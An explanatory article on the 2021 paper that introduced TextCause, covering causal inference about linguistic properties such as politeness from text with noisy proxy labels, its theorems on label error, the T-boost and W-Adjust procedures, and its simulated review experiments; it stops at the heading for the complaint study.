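# Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties, the 2021 paper that introduced TextCause

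## The effect to be measured and the assumptions it needs

Causal inference from text estimates how a property of writing affects what happens after people read it, using a collection of documents and a record of the outcomes. A typical question is whether a polite complaint gets a faster answer than a rude one. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* addresses such questions when nobody has run an experiment. The analyst has only the complaints, a list of which ones the company answered on time, and a program's guess at which ones are polite. Reid Pryzant, Dallas Card and Dan Jurafsky of Stanford, Victor Veitch of Chicago, and Dhanya Sridhar of Columbia presented the paper in June 2021 at NAACL, the North American conference on computational linguistics. They defined the effect as the result of an intervention on the writer and stated the assumptions needed to estimate it from observed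 text. They also proved a limit on how much faulty labels can distort the estimate, and used that result to build an estimation procedure, TextCause.

Keith, Jensen and O'Connor (2020), in *Text and Causal Inference*, sort earlier causal studies by whether text is the treatment (the supposed cause), the outcome, a mediator between the two, or a confounder that distorts the comparison. Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, used text as the treatment. In their experiment, 1,886 voters rated randomly assigned biographies of political candidates. A statistical model picked out ten features of the biographies, and they then estimated how these were associated with the ratings. Imai and Nakamura (2026) later reused the experiment in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences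 Using Texts*, dealt with text as treatment and as outcome. In an example similar to the politeness question, they studied 113,424 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and estimated that more detailed complaints raised the chance of a prompt response, while complaints about debt collection lowered it. Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, used text as the confounder. They studied whether including a theorem helps a paper's chances at a conference. Because technical subjects demand theorems and may have different acceptance rates, they used the abstract to account for a paper's subject. Pryzant and colleagues put text in both roles at once, since the same complaint supplies the politeness and most of what might distort its apparent effect. They also name the property in advance, whereas Fong and Grimmer let a model discover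 it. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, still divide the field by whether the property is named in advance or discovered.

### Treatment, outcome and confounder

Write T for the treatment, with T = 1 for a polite complaint and T = 0 for any other, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the company answers within 15 days. The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean change in the outcome if every complaint were polite rather than none:

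ψ = E[Y ; do(T = 1)] − E[Y ; do(T = 0)]

E stands for an average. The expression do(T = 1), a notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means intervening to make every complaint polite, including those whose writers would have been rude. E[Y | T = 1], by contrast, is the average of Y among complaints that happen to be polite. Only this average can be computed directly from a data set, because each complaint was sent in one form and nobody knows how the company would have treated it in the other.

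The two averages differ when there is a confounder, something linked to the treatment that also affects the outcome. An invented set of 1,000 complaints on two topics can illustrate this.

| Topic | Polite complaints | Answered on time | Other complaints | Answered on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | 400 | 90% | 100 | 80% |
| Mortgage | 100 | 60% | 400 | 50% |

Across both topics, 420 of the 500 polite complaints got a timely answer (84%), against 280 of the other 500 (56%), a raw gap of 28 points. Within each topic, the gap is only 10 points. The remaining 18 points arise because four-fifths of the polite complaints concern bank accounts, against one-fifth of the others, and companies in this example answer bank complaints on time 30 points more often, whatever the tone.

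In Pearl's vocabulary, topic opens a backdoor path between politeness and the answer, a connection that does not run from the treatment to the outcome. When the analyst has a record of every confounder, here C, the backdoor-adjustment formula closes the path:

ψ = E_C [ E[Y | T = 1, C] − E[Y | T = 0, C] ]

The adjustment groups the complaints by C, takes the difference in the rate of timely answers between polite and other complaints within each group, and averages the differences, weighted by group size. Both groups here are the same size and both differences are 10 points, so the adjusted effect is 10 points. The do-notation gives the same result. If all 1,000 complaints were polite, 90% of one half and 60% of the other would get a timely answer, or 75% overall. If none were polite, 65% would.

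### The causal graph

The invented table has a column for topic. Real complaints carry much of what might confound the comparison in their wording, and nobody has written it down in a column. Pryzant and colleagues therefore draw a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, in which the property appears once as the writer meant it and again as the reader took it. Its variables are these:

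- **T**, the intended property: whether the writer means to be polite.
- **Z**, the other properties that the writer conveys, knowingly or not, such as topic, brevity or sentiment. T and Z usually go together, and a two-headed arrow joins them.
- **W**, the text itself, which T and Z both shape.
- **T̃**, the perceived property: whether the reader takes the text as polite.
- **Z̃**, the perceived rest: whatever else the reader gathers from the text.
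- **Y**, the outcome, which the reader produces on the basis of T̃ and Z̃.
- **T̂**, the proxy label: the guess that a classifier or a word list makes from W.

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. No arrow runs directly from T to Y, because the writer's intention can affect the reader only through the words. There is also none from T̂ to Y, because the person at the complaints desk never sees the classifier's score.

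The distinction between meaning as intended and meaning as received is an old one in literary theory and linguistics. Its use here is that it separates two hypothetical experiments. In one of them somebody gives instructions to writers, and the result is the writer's effect:

ψ^wri = E[Y ; do(T = 1)] − E[Y ; do(T = 0)]

Pryzant and colleagues want to estimate this quantity, which has the advantage that one could, in theory, measure it in an experiment by telling some people to write politely and others not to. It can't be calculated directly from the observed complaints because the analyst sees neither T nor Z, so the backdoor path through Z stays open. For example, people who mean to be polite may also tend to write about matters that companies settle quickly. Holding the text W fixed instead of Z would remove the effect along with the confounding, because the writer's intention affects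 the outcome only through the text and so makes no difference among complaints with identical words.

The other experiment acts on the reader's perception, and gives the reader's effect:

ψ^rea = E[Y ; do(T̃ = 1)] − E[Y ; do(T̃ = 0)]

The effect of the agent's perception is harder to picture, because we have to imagine the agent taking the same complaint as polite or as not polite while everything else about it stays the same. But this effect is easier to compute, because the text W comes before the treatment T̃ instead of after it. The confounding runs from T̃ back to W and on through Z̃ to Y, and the analyst can adjust for W because it is observed.

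### Theorem 1 and its proof

Adjusting for every word of W would go too far, since the words settle whether the reader sees politeness and would leave no polite and impolite complaints to compare. Pryzant and colleagues adjust for less. They let Z̃ = f(W) be a function of the words such that E[Y | W] = E[Y | T̃, Z̃]; in other words, the perceived property and the perceived rest together carry everything in the text that bears on the expected outcome. Theorem 1 then has three assumptions:

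1. **No unobserved confounding.** W blocks the backdoor paths between T̃ and Y.
2. **Agreement of intent and perception.** T = T̃.
3. **Overlap.** For some constant ε > 0, the probability P(T̃ = 1 | Z̃) always lies between ε and 1 − ε. Whatever the rest of the text is like, some such texts strike the reader as polite and some do not.

Under these assumptions,

ψ^rea = E_W [ E[Y | T̃ = 1, Z̃ = f(W)] − E[Y | T̃ = 0, Z̃ = f(W)] ]

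and ψ^rea equals ψ^wri. The formula is the backdoor adjustment again, with the perceived rest of the text where the invented example had the topic.

Let μ(t) = E[Y ; do(T̃ = t)] be the average outcome when an intervention sets the perception to t.

- An overall average is the average of the averages for each text, so μ(t) = E_W [ E[Y | W ; do(T̃ = t)] ].
- By the definition of Z̃, the pair T̃ and Z̃ can stand in for W, so μ(t) = E_W [ E[Y | T̃, Z̃ ; do(T̃ = t)] ].
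- With no confounding outside the text, complaints that readers happened to find polite can stand in for complaints that an intervention made them find polite, provided the two are alike in Z̃. Overlap ensures that there are such complaints at every value of Z̃. The do therefore drops out, and μ(t) = E_W [ E[Y | T̃ = t, Z̃] ].

Subtracting μ(0) from μ(1) gives the formula for the reader's effect. Pryzant and colleagues also claim that the writer's effect is equal to the reader's effect. They base this claim on the agreement between intent and perception, but don't derive it.

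### The assumptions at the complaints desk

A company that is short of staff answers complaints late. If its backlog is unrelated to the tone of the complaints, this only adds noise. But the backlog biases the estimate if it also affects perceived politeness. Weeks of unanswered calls may make customers curt, or a hurried agent may read rudeness into a neutral letter. Unless the letters mention the backlog, W contains no information about it, and the analyst will attribute the effect of a short queue to politeness. Recording which company each complaint concerns lets the analyst adjust for lasting differences between companies, but not for a backlog that comes and goes.

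Egami and colleagues had worried about the same assumption on the same kind of data. They noted that people who write certain sorts of complaint may be less able to help the Bureau resolve them, and that members of minorities may get slower or more hostile responses and may also write about different topics. They replied that many of their estimated effects were too large for this to be the whole explanation, which is a fair defence only when the effect is large.

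Assigning texts to readers at random would address the backlog but not Z. As Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) explain in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, randomization assigns whole texts, so an unmeasured feature can still be correlated with the one of interest. Even in a randomized study, a plain comparison of averages is therefore valid only if the unmeasured features are independent of the measured one or have no effect on the outcome.

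Sarcasm is the most obvious reason that intent and perception might differ. A customer may sarcastically thank the bank for its prompt attention after six months of silence, and the agent may take it as courtesy. Conversely, someone writing in a second language may intend respect but seem brusque. Neither case affects the formula for the reader's effect, which contains only T̃, but both make that effect an unreliable guide to what writers would gain by trying to be polite. Suppose that perceived politeness raises the outcome of every complaint by 10 points, that one in five people who try to be polite fail to come across that way, and that those who don't try never seem polite. Trying to be polite then raises the outcome by 8 points on average, rather than 10.

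Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, adopt the same set-up but make the condition stricter by requiring intention to equal perception under every intervention as well as in the observed data. This seems right for the purpose, because an instruction to write politely also reaches habitually blunt people, and the existing complaints may contain few of their attempts at courtesy. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) observe in *The Confounder Trap* that the assumption is safest where particular words define the property. Politeness is less clear-cut than, say, the use of the word "hated" in a review, which a reader can hardly miss.

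The invented table satisfies overlap, since 80% of bank complaints and 20% of mortgage complaints are polite. If all 500 mortgage complaints had been rude, there would be no polite ones to average over, and collecting more data of the same kind would not help. Politeness probably occurs in complaints on every topic, but other properties are more closely tied to topic. For example, the model of Egami and colleagues found a feature in the Bureau's complaints whose keywords included "fcra" (the Fair Credit Reporting Act), "credit report", "violation" and "law". Someone who wanted to measure the effect of citing that statute would presumably find few citations outside disputes over credit reports, and so could hardly separate the effect of the citation from that of the topic.

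### The assumption that Theorem 1 leaves unstated

A further condition, not in the list, is that the confounding features are not functions of the treatment feature, so changing the property must leave them unchanged. Imai and Nakamura point out that most earlier studies, including that of Pryzant and colleagues, assume this implicitly. They credit Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, with stating the assumption explicitly. Daoud and his co-authors use the term treatment leakage for cases where the treatment affects the text that the analyst meant to use for adjustment. They note that the effect may be spread through a document's overall tone, so that no one can cut out the affected passages.

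The writer's effect and the reader's effect can differ because the causal graph has an arrow from T to W and another from W to Z̃. An instruction to the writer can therefore change the perceived rest of the text as well as the perceived politeness, and only the reader's effect holds that rest fixed. Suppose that seeming polite raises the outcome by 10 points, but that people who receive the instruction also write longer letters, with more background and detail, and that the extra length lowers the outcome by 4. The reader's effect is then 10 and the writer's effect is 6, even if every reader perceives every intention correctly and all three listed assumptions hold. The extra detail could just as well help, given what Egami and his co-authors found about detailed complaints, and the writer's effect would then be larger than the reader's.

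Using a language model for the rewriting does not by itself solve this problem. Imai and Nakamura warn that such a model has learned which words go together in real texts, so an instruction to change one concept may also change others that usually accompany it. Their remedy begins by stating the condition explicitly. They call it separability, and it requires that the property not be a deterministic function of the confounding features and that those features not vary as a function of the property. For the candidate biographies, this means one must be able to imagine the same biography with and without a military career.

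Gui and Veitch respond by measuring a narrower effect. They divide the text into a part that depends only on the treatment, a part that depends only on the other properties, and a part that depends on both, and they count only the effect that runs through the first part. In a complaint, a "please" might depend only on politeness and the account details only on the topic, while the way the writer describes a foreclosure might depend on both. Neubrander and colleagues likewise separate the effect of the perceived property, with the other attributes held fixed, from the effect of assigning a text its label, which may change those attributes too.

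Which of these effects to estimate depends on how the result will be used. A consumer group that plans to advise people to write politely needs to know what happens when they follow the advice, including any effect of their letters getting longer. A regulator who suspects that agents reward courtesy for its own sake needs the effect with everything else held constant. In *Text-Transport*, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the effect that includes such accompanying changes the natural effect of an attribute and the other the isolated effect, and they estimate the natural one. Their example is optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so it is hard to say what the effect of optimism without the emotion would mean. A year later, *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) set out to estimate the isolated effect, which requires approximating all the language outside the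 attribute. The estimate is biased if that approximation leaves out something that matters.

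## The TextCause procedure, from noisy label to estimate

The formula in Theorem 1 contains the reader's perception T̃, which complaint records don't include. Pryzant and colleagues therefore put the proxy label T̂ in its place:

ψ^proxy = E_W [ E[Y | T̂ = 1, Z̃ = f(W)] − E[Y | T̂ = 0, Z̃ = f(W)] ]

This is the proxy effect, the adjusted difference in outcomes between texts with a positive label and texts with a negative one. It is useful only because the analyst can estimate it and Theorem 2 relates it to the reader's effect.

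### Theorem 2: what label errors do to the effect

Take texts of one kind, meaning texts with the same perceived rest Z̃. Let E1 be their average outcome when the reader perceives the property and E0 their average outcome when the reader does not, so that E1 − E0 is the effect within this kind of text. The label can be wrong in two ways:

- ε0 = P(T̃ = 0 | T̂ = 1, Z̃), the chance that a positive label is wrong
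- ε1 = P(T̃ = 1 | T̂ = 0, Z̃), the chance that a negative label is wrong

The texts with a positive label are a mixture, so their average outcome is (1 − ε0)E1 + ε0E0. For the texts with a negative label it is ε1E1 + (1 − ε1)E0. Subtracting the second from the first leaves (E1 − E0)(1 − ε0 − ε1), and averaging over all texts gives the theorem:

ψ^proxy = E_W [ (E1 − E0)(1 − ε0 − ε1) ]

(The printed proof has a sign slip in its middle lines but arrives at the right result.)

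Suppose that companies answer 75% of complaints on time if the agent finds them polite and 65% if not, and that ε0 is 0.1 and ε1 is 0.2. The complaints with a positive label then get a timely answer 74% of the time and the rest 67% of the time, so the 10-point effect shows up as 7 points.

The mixture step assumes that, given the perceived property and the rest of the text, the label provides no further information about the outcome. This should hold if Z̃ contains everything else the reader responds to, because the label comes from the words alone. In practice, the analyst has only an approximation to Z̃. Suppose a classifier mistakes formal closing phrases for politeness, lawyers use such phrases, and companies answer lawyers quickly. If the adjustment fails to capture that a lawyer wrote the letter, letters wrongly labelled polite will get unusually quick replies, and the label will seem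 to have an effect even if politeness has none.

Labels from large language models may well break the condition. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted such labels by 12 to 13 points and that context changes shifted them by 69 to 85. It warns that such systematic errors can exaggerate or reverse an estimated relationship as well as shrink it.

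### When the proxy effect is only too small

If the condition on the label holds, two further conditions guarantee that the proxy effect has the same sign as the reader's effect but is smaller in magnitude. First, the label must be better than chance in every kind of text, so that ε0 + ε1 is below 1. Second, the property's effect must have the same sign in every kind of text. Pryzant and colleagues state both conditions and leave the analyst to judge whether the second holds.

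Pryzant and colleagues call the theorem a novel result for causal inference with proxy treatments. But econometricians already knew that ignoring errors in a yes-or-no treatment biases the estimated effect towards zero, as Lewbel (2007) showed in *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Misclassification*. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment*, derive an equivalent expression for the bias and describe it as straightforward to compute. Pryzant and colleagues add the application to text, where the same document supplies both the label and the adjustment.

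The loss can be large even with a good classifier. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 complaints are polite, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It correctly labels 90 of the polite complaints as polite, but also mislabels 90 of the 900 others. Half of its positive labels are wrong, so ε0 is 0.5. Only 10 of its 820 negative labels are wrong, so ε1 is about 0.01. The multiplier is 0.49, which means the estimate loses about half of the effect. If half of the complaints were polite, the same classifier would preserve 80% of the effect. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, likewise warn that substantial bias can remain when more than 90% of labels are correct.

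The proxy effect can have the wrong sign if the true effect differs in sign between kinds of text and the label's error rates differ between them too. Suppose politeness raises the rate of timely answers by 10 points in half of the complaints, where ε0 + ε1 is 0.6, and lowers it by 6 points in the other half, where ε0 + ε1 is 0.1. The true average effect is +2 points. Label errors shrink the 10-point increase to 4 points and the 6-point decrease to 5.4, so the proxy effect is (4 − 5.4)/2, or −0.7 points. If ε0 + ε1 were the same in all texts, both effects would shrink by the same proportion and the average would keep its sign.

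### Theorem 3: the estimate without adjustment

An analyst might skip the adjustment and compare the complaints with positive labels to the rest. We can test this on the invented bank and mortgage complaints, for which the true effect is 10 points, using the classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

| Topic | Positive label | Answered on time | Negative label | Answered on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
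| Bank account | 370 | 89.7% | 130 | 83.1% |
| Mortgage | 130 | 56.9% | 370 | 50.3% |
| Both | 500 | 81.2% | 500 | 58.8% |

Within each topic the gap is about two-thirds of the true effect, as Theorem 2 predicts when the errors add up to about a third. Across both topics it is 22.4 points, more than twice the true effect. Theorem 3 gives the general expression for this unadjusted gap:

ψ^naive = E_W [ E[Y | T̃ = 1, W] α(W) − E[Y | T̃ = 0, W] β(W) ]

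α(W) = P(T̃ = 1, T̂ = 1 | W) / P(T̂ = 1) − P(T̃ = 1, T̂ = 0 | W) / P(T̂ = 0)

β(W) = P(T̃ = 0, T̂ = 0 | W) / P(T̂ = 0) − P(T̃ = 0, T̂ = 1 | W) / P(T̂ = 1)

In Theorem 2, E1 and E0 have the same weight, so only their difference matters. Here the weights α and β can differ, and when they do, the general level of the outcome also affects the estimate. With topic in place of W, α is 1.28 and β is 0.32 for bank complaints, and the values are reversed for mortgages, so the faster service on bank complaints pushes the estimate up. If politeness made no difference, and companies answered 80% of all bank complaints and 50% of all mortgage complaints on time, the proxy effect would be zero but the unadjusted gap would still be 14.4 points. The bias of the unadjusted estimate is therefore not limited by the size of the true effect.

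Pryzant and colleagues attribute this bias to correlation between the label's errors and the outcome, which they call similar to confounding but mathematically distinct. In this example, most of the bias is ordinary confounding, since perfect labels would give a larger gap of 28 points.

### T-boost: relabelling what the word list missed

Theorem 2 gives the analyst two jobs: to make the label as accurate as possible, and to adjust for the rest of the text. TextCause has a stage for each. The first, T-boost, works as follows:

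1. Label every text with the word list. T̂ is 1 if the text contains a word from the list and 0 otherwise.
2. Train a classifier to predict T̂ from the text. Pryzant and colleagues use logistic regression on word counts, with a vocabulary of 2,000 words.
3. Leave every positive label alone. Change a negative label to positive if the classifier gives the text a probability above 0.5.
4. Use the revised label, T̂*, from then on.

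T-boost trains a classifier on the same noisy labels it is meant to improve. The idea is that texts with listed words also contain other signs of the property, and the classifier learns these signs and finds them in texts without any listed word. A classifier that reproduced the word list perfectly would change no labels, so T-boost depends on some predictions differing from the word-list labels, and on most of the texts where they differ having the property.

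T-boost changes only negative labels because a text with a listed word usually has the property, but many texts express it in other ways. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 similar complaints are polite, and that a word list finds 250 of them and wrongly labels 10 others as polite. Then ε0 is 0.04, ε1 is 0.34, and 62% of the effect remains. If T-boost then relabels another 150 polite complaints and 30 others as polite, ε0 rises to 0.09, but ε1 falls to 0.18, and 73% of the effect remains.

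Pryzant and colleagues tested this choice on semi-synthetic data, which combined real Amazon music reviews with simulated clicks on the product. The treatment was a positive review, and the label came from a list of positive words. The estimates are in percentage points and adjust for the type of product but not for the text.

| Label | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| True perception | 15.54 |
| Word list | 11.21 |
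| T-boost, negative labels only | 14.60 |
| T-boost, all labels | 10.00 |

When the classifier could also change positive labels, the estimate was worse than with no relabelling, because the classifier reversed many correct labels. The figure of 14.60 is encouraging but doesn't prove that the new labels are nearly perfect, since confounding through the text could also have raised it.

The relabelling can itself add confounding. If polite complaints are mostly about bank accounts, a word such as "deposit" will help predict a positive label, and the classifier will label some curt complaints about deposits as polite. In a variant, Pryzant and colleagues restricted the classifier to the 2,000 words most correlated with the type of product, for which they could adjust directly. That gave 13.30, which improved on the word list, but by less than T-boost without the restriction.

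T-boost is also unsuitable for some sources of labels. In the example where one complaint in ten is polite, half of the classifier's positive labels are wrong. T-boost would keep all of those wrong labels and might add more.

### W-Adjust: predicting the outcome both ways

The second stage uses the revised labels to estimate the proxy effect. It approximates the rest of the text, as readers perceive it, by training DistilBERT to predict the outcome. DistilBERT is a compact version of the language model BERT, with 66 million parameters. BERT was trained on large amounts of text to predict hidden words.

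1. DistilBERT reads the text and turns it into a vector of 768 numbers, b(W). This is the model's output for a special marker placed before the first word.
2. Two small prediction formulas, or heads, take this vector together with any recorded covariates C, such as the company or the product. One head predicts the outcome for a positive label and the other for a negative label. For label t, the prediction is Q̂(t) = σ(M_t^b · b(W) + M_t^c · c + k), where c encodes the covariates, the M's are weights that the model learns, k is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.
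3. Training compares the actual outcome of each text with the prediction of the head that matches its label. A text with a positive label therefore adjusts the weights of the first head only, but every text adjusts DistilBERT itself.
4. The quantity that training minimises, the loss, also includes BERT's original task of guessing hidden words. Pryzant and colleagues took this term from Veitch, Sridhar and Blei, and gave it a weight of 1.0 against 0.1 for the outcome. Presumably it keeps the model from losing its general grasp of language while it learns from a few thousand outcomes.
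5. After training, both heads make a prediction for every text, whatever its label. The estimate is the average of Q̂(1) − Q̂(0).

For a curt complaint about a mortgage, the heads might predict a 58% chance of a timely answer with a positive label and 50% with a negative one. The difference of 8 percentage points is then averaged with the differences for the other complaints. The first prediction relies on what the model learned from other complaints, since this one has a negative label.

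Pryzant and colleagues expect the vector to capture the confounding part of the text, because a vector that predicts the outcome well should keep the features that matter to the reader and can drop those that matter only for the label. However, nothing in the loss keeps signs of politeness out of the vector, which puts overlap at risk. W-Adjust is also an outcome-only estimator. It does not estimate the propensity score, the probability that a text has the property given what is being adjusted for, so it has no second model to compensate if the outcome predictions are wrong.

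### Correcting the label error instead

Even if both stages work perfectly, TextCause estimates the proxy effect, which remains somewhat attenuated as long as the labels contain errors. An analyst who knows more about the errors can try to correct for them.

Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, adapted a matrix correction from Pearl that requires the classifier's error rates. In the invented data, companies answered 260 mortgage complaints on time, and the classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity labels 74 of them polite. If x of them really are polite, then 0.9x + 0.1(260 − x) = 74, so x is 60. The same calculation gives 40 polite complaints among those answered late, so the rate of timely answers among polite mortgage complaints is 60%, which is correct. Repeating this for every combination of covariate and outcome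 recovers the full table, and ordinary adjustment then gives the effect.

Solving for x requires dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. If the classifier is poor, this divisor is close to zero and magnifies any mistake in the counts or error rates. Wood-Doughty and his co-authors tested the method on simulated data and Yelp reviews, learning the error rates from a small training set, and their corrected estimates varied enormously. On the simulated data, the uncorrected estimate seemed to do better, probably because the classifier was nearly perfect and left little to correct. They suggest using the correction to bound the error when the error rates are uncertain. Pryzant and colleagues use a version of the correction with the true error rates as a benchmark, and they consider it an advantage that their own method doesn't need those rates.

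The other common remedy is to have people label a random subsample. Egami and Shin describe a leading version, design-based supervised learning, for the case in which the uncertain label is an explanatory variable in a regression. For each text i, the regression normally has a term m_i that depends on the outcome, the label and the covariates. The method replaces it with

m_i(predicted label) + (R_i / ρ_i) × [ m_i(human label) − m_i(predicted label) ]

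where R_i is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and ρ_i is the probability of choosing that text for labelling. If people label 500 of 10,000 complaints at random, each of their corrections counts 20 times, to stand in for the complaints that nobody checked. On average the sum is what human labels for all the texts would have given, however bad the predictions are. Better predictions only make the estimate more precise. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, similarly conclude that valid estimates from language-model labels require a small validation sample.

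This guarantee is stronger than Theorem 2's because it needs no assumption about the errors or the sign of the effect. But it covers only the label. The regression still adjusts only for the covariates the analyst includes, so confounding through the text remains a separate problem. The human labels must also match the agent's perception, and a hired coder may judge rudeness differently.

Recent work tries to get more out of each human label:

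- *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses a language model's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label. It needed over 25% fewer human labels in each of three tasks, one of which was politeness.
- *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) cautions against simply overwriting the model's labels wherever a human label exists, since the errors in the remaining texts can still bias the result.
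- *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, affects how efficient the corrected estimate is.

Egami and Shin propose a method for cases with no human labels. It uses three or more imperfect labels, for example from different language models, and infers their error rates from the pattern of agreement. It rescales each label as (label − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate). With a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a positive label becomes 1.125 and a negative one −0.125, so the rescaled labels average 1 among polite texts and 0 among the others. The final estimator combines several such rescaled labels so that small mistakes in the estimated rates largely cancel.

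This approach assumes that the labels err independently, given the true label, the outcome and observed features of the text. Sarcasm that every model misclassifies would violate this assumption unless those features captured the sarcasm. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen's method needs only one label that is better than chance and a second variable related to the treatment. But it requires these two and the outcome to be independent given the true treatment and the covariates, which is a strong assumption when both measurements come from the same letter.

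### Better classifiers and better estimates

A more accurate classifier doesn't always give a better estimate of the effect. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021), in *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, generated texts with known causal effects and compared four estimation methods. There, the text contains information about an unrecorded confounder, not the treatment. Two of the methods use a classifier to estimate the propensity score from the text. On texts generated by the language model GPT-2, more accurate classifiers did not produce smaller errors in the estimated effect (the correlations were 0.11 and 0.01). A classifier can get better at predicting who gets the treatment without getting closer to the true propensity score, which depends on the unrecorded confounder.

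Higher classifier accuracy helped the measurement-error correction, in which the classifier guesses the missing variable itself. The correlation between accuracy and the estimate's error was −0.57, and whenever accuracy exceeded 80%, the estimate was within 0.05 of the true effect of 0.1. But once there were about 200 hand-labelled examples with complete records, analysing those alone worked as well on average as the correction.

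TextCause resembles the second case, because its label is a guess at the treatment. But the condition in Theorem 2 is not overall accuracy. If one complaint in ten is polite, a program that labels every complaint impolite is 90% accurate but useless. In the example with mixed effects, removing all label errors from the half where politeness hurts would make the labels more accurate but move the proxy effect from −0.7 to −1, further from the true value of +2.

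## What the paper's own tests and the complaint study showed

Pryzant and colleagues tested TextCause mainly on the semi-synthetic music reviews, because they could calculate the true effect there. They then applied it to real complaints, for which the true effect of politeness is unknown.

### Simulated clicks on real reviews

The data set has 17,000 Amazon reviews of CDs, vinyl records and mp3s. A review counts as positive if it has five stars and as negative if it has one or two, and Pryzant and colleagues left out the reviews in between. Since reviewers choose the stars themselves, the stars stand for both the writer's intention and the reader's perception, so the two agree by construction. The probability that a review leads to a click is

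P(click) = σ( β_t T̃ + β_c (π(C) − β_o) + noise )

Here T̃ is 1 for a positive review, C records whether the product is a CD, and π(C) is the share of positive reviews for that type of product. The constants β_t and β_c set the strength of the treatment and of the confounding, β_o is an offset, and σ turns the sum into a probability.

Pryzant and colleagues tested all eight combinations of weak or strong treatment, weak or strong confounding, and low or high noise, and ran each experiment with 100 random seeds. The first two columns of figures below come from the settings with weak treatment and low noise. The last column gives the average distance from the truth over all eight settings. All figures are in percentage points.

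| Estimator | Weak confounding | Strong confounding | Mean distance from truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 9.92 | 10.03 | 0 |
| Word list, unadjusted | 6.84 | 7.66 | 3.58 |
| Word list, adjusted for product type | 6.67 | 6.73 | 4.43 |
| Labels with 7% random errors, adjusted for product type | 8.25 | 8.27 | 2.35 |
| T-boost alone | 8.11 | 8.16 | 2.51 |
| W-Adjust alone | 7.82 | 8.57 | 2.39 |
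| TextCause (both stages) | 9.42 | 10.27 | 0.37 |
| Correction with known error rates | 9.73 | 9.82 | 0.13 |

TextCause comes much closer to the true effect than any other method an analyst could use without knowing the label's error rates. Neither of its stages does well alone, and each is slightly worse on average than a plain comparison within product types that uses a 93% accurate label.

In the paper's results, TextCause overshoots the true effect in all four settings with strong confounding, although Pryzant and colleagues write that the methods that adjust for text always attenuated it. The overshoots are only 0.02 to 0.25 points, and with standard errors of up to half a point, any one of them could be due to chance.

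The change from weak to strong confounding is more worrying. The true effect rises by at most 0.3 points, and so do the estimates that adjust for product type alone. TextCause rises by 0.7 to 1.1 points, about as much as the estimate with no adjustment at all (0.6 to 1.0). W-Adjust receives the product type as a covariate, but it seems to leave most of this confounding in the estimate. Label errors lower the estimate and confounding raises it, so some of TextCause's accuracy under strong confounding probably comes from these two errors cancelling. This would also explain why adjusting the word-list estimate for product type made it worse, since the adjustment would have removed the upward error and left the downward one.

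The test also lacks the problem W-Adjust is meant to solve, a confounder that can be measured only from the text. Apart from noise, clicks depend only on the stars and the product type, and the estimators are given the product type directly. Comparing reviews within each product type therefore removes all the confounding, so the higher estimates from W-Adjust must have some other source, which Pryzant and colleagues don't identify.

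The benefit also varies with the source of the labels. In the setting used to test T-boost's relabelling, the true effect was 15.54 points. W-Adjust raised the estimate from 11.21 to 15.01 with labels from the word list, from 7.83 to 13.88 with labels from a BERT model, and from 12.34 to 13.30 with randomly corrupted labels. With the randomly corrupted labels, T-boost without the text adjustment came slightly closer to the true effect, at 13.59.

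### A test in which the simple estimate has the wrong sign

Theorem 2 is most useful if it keeps the sign of the estimated effect correct, since an analyst may accept an estimate that is too small but not one with the wrong sign. To test this, Pryzant and colleagues built a case in which positive reviews strongly reduce clicks.

| Estimator | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −14.99 | 0.1 |
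| Word list, adjusted for product type | 6.29 | 0.3 |
| T-boost | 4.18 | 0.5 |
| TextCause | 0.50 | 1.3 |

*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* counts this as a success because TextCause brought the estimate down to about zero, the edge of the range that Theorem 2 allows. That is an improvement on +6.29, but an estimate of 0.50 with a standard error of 1.3 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so TextCause did not recover the direction of the effect. An analyst with only this result would conclude that positive reviews make little or no difference, when the true effect is a drop of 15 points.

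It is also unclear why the word list's estimate had the wrong sign. If clicks depend only on stars and product type, as in the main test, then a label that is better than chance within each product type must give an estimate with the right sign after adjustment for product type. Either the word list did worse than chance here, in which case Theorem 2's guarantee doesn't apply, or this simulation differed from the main one in a way the paper doesn't describe.

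### How accurate the label must be

In a third test, Pryzant and colleagues varied the accuracy of the label by dropping subsets of the data. Estimates from W-Adjust and TextCause, the two methods that adjust for text, stayed below the true effect, as Theorem 2 predicts. Estimates from the word list and T-boost were too high, and their error grew as the labels became more accurate.

Estimates that stayed below the true effect were not always closer to it. When the labels were less than 90% accurate, both the word list and T-boost could give better estimates than TextCause. Below 80%, no method came near the true effect. This accuracy is hard to reach for a property like politeness, on which human readers often disagree, and an analyst needs some hand-labelled texts to check it. Pryzant and colleagues don't report how accurate their politeness labels are on the complaints.

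### The complaint study

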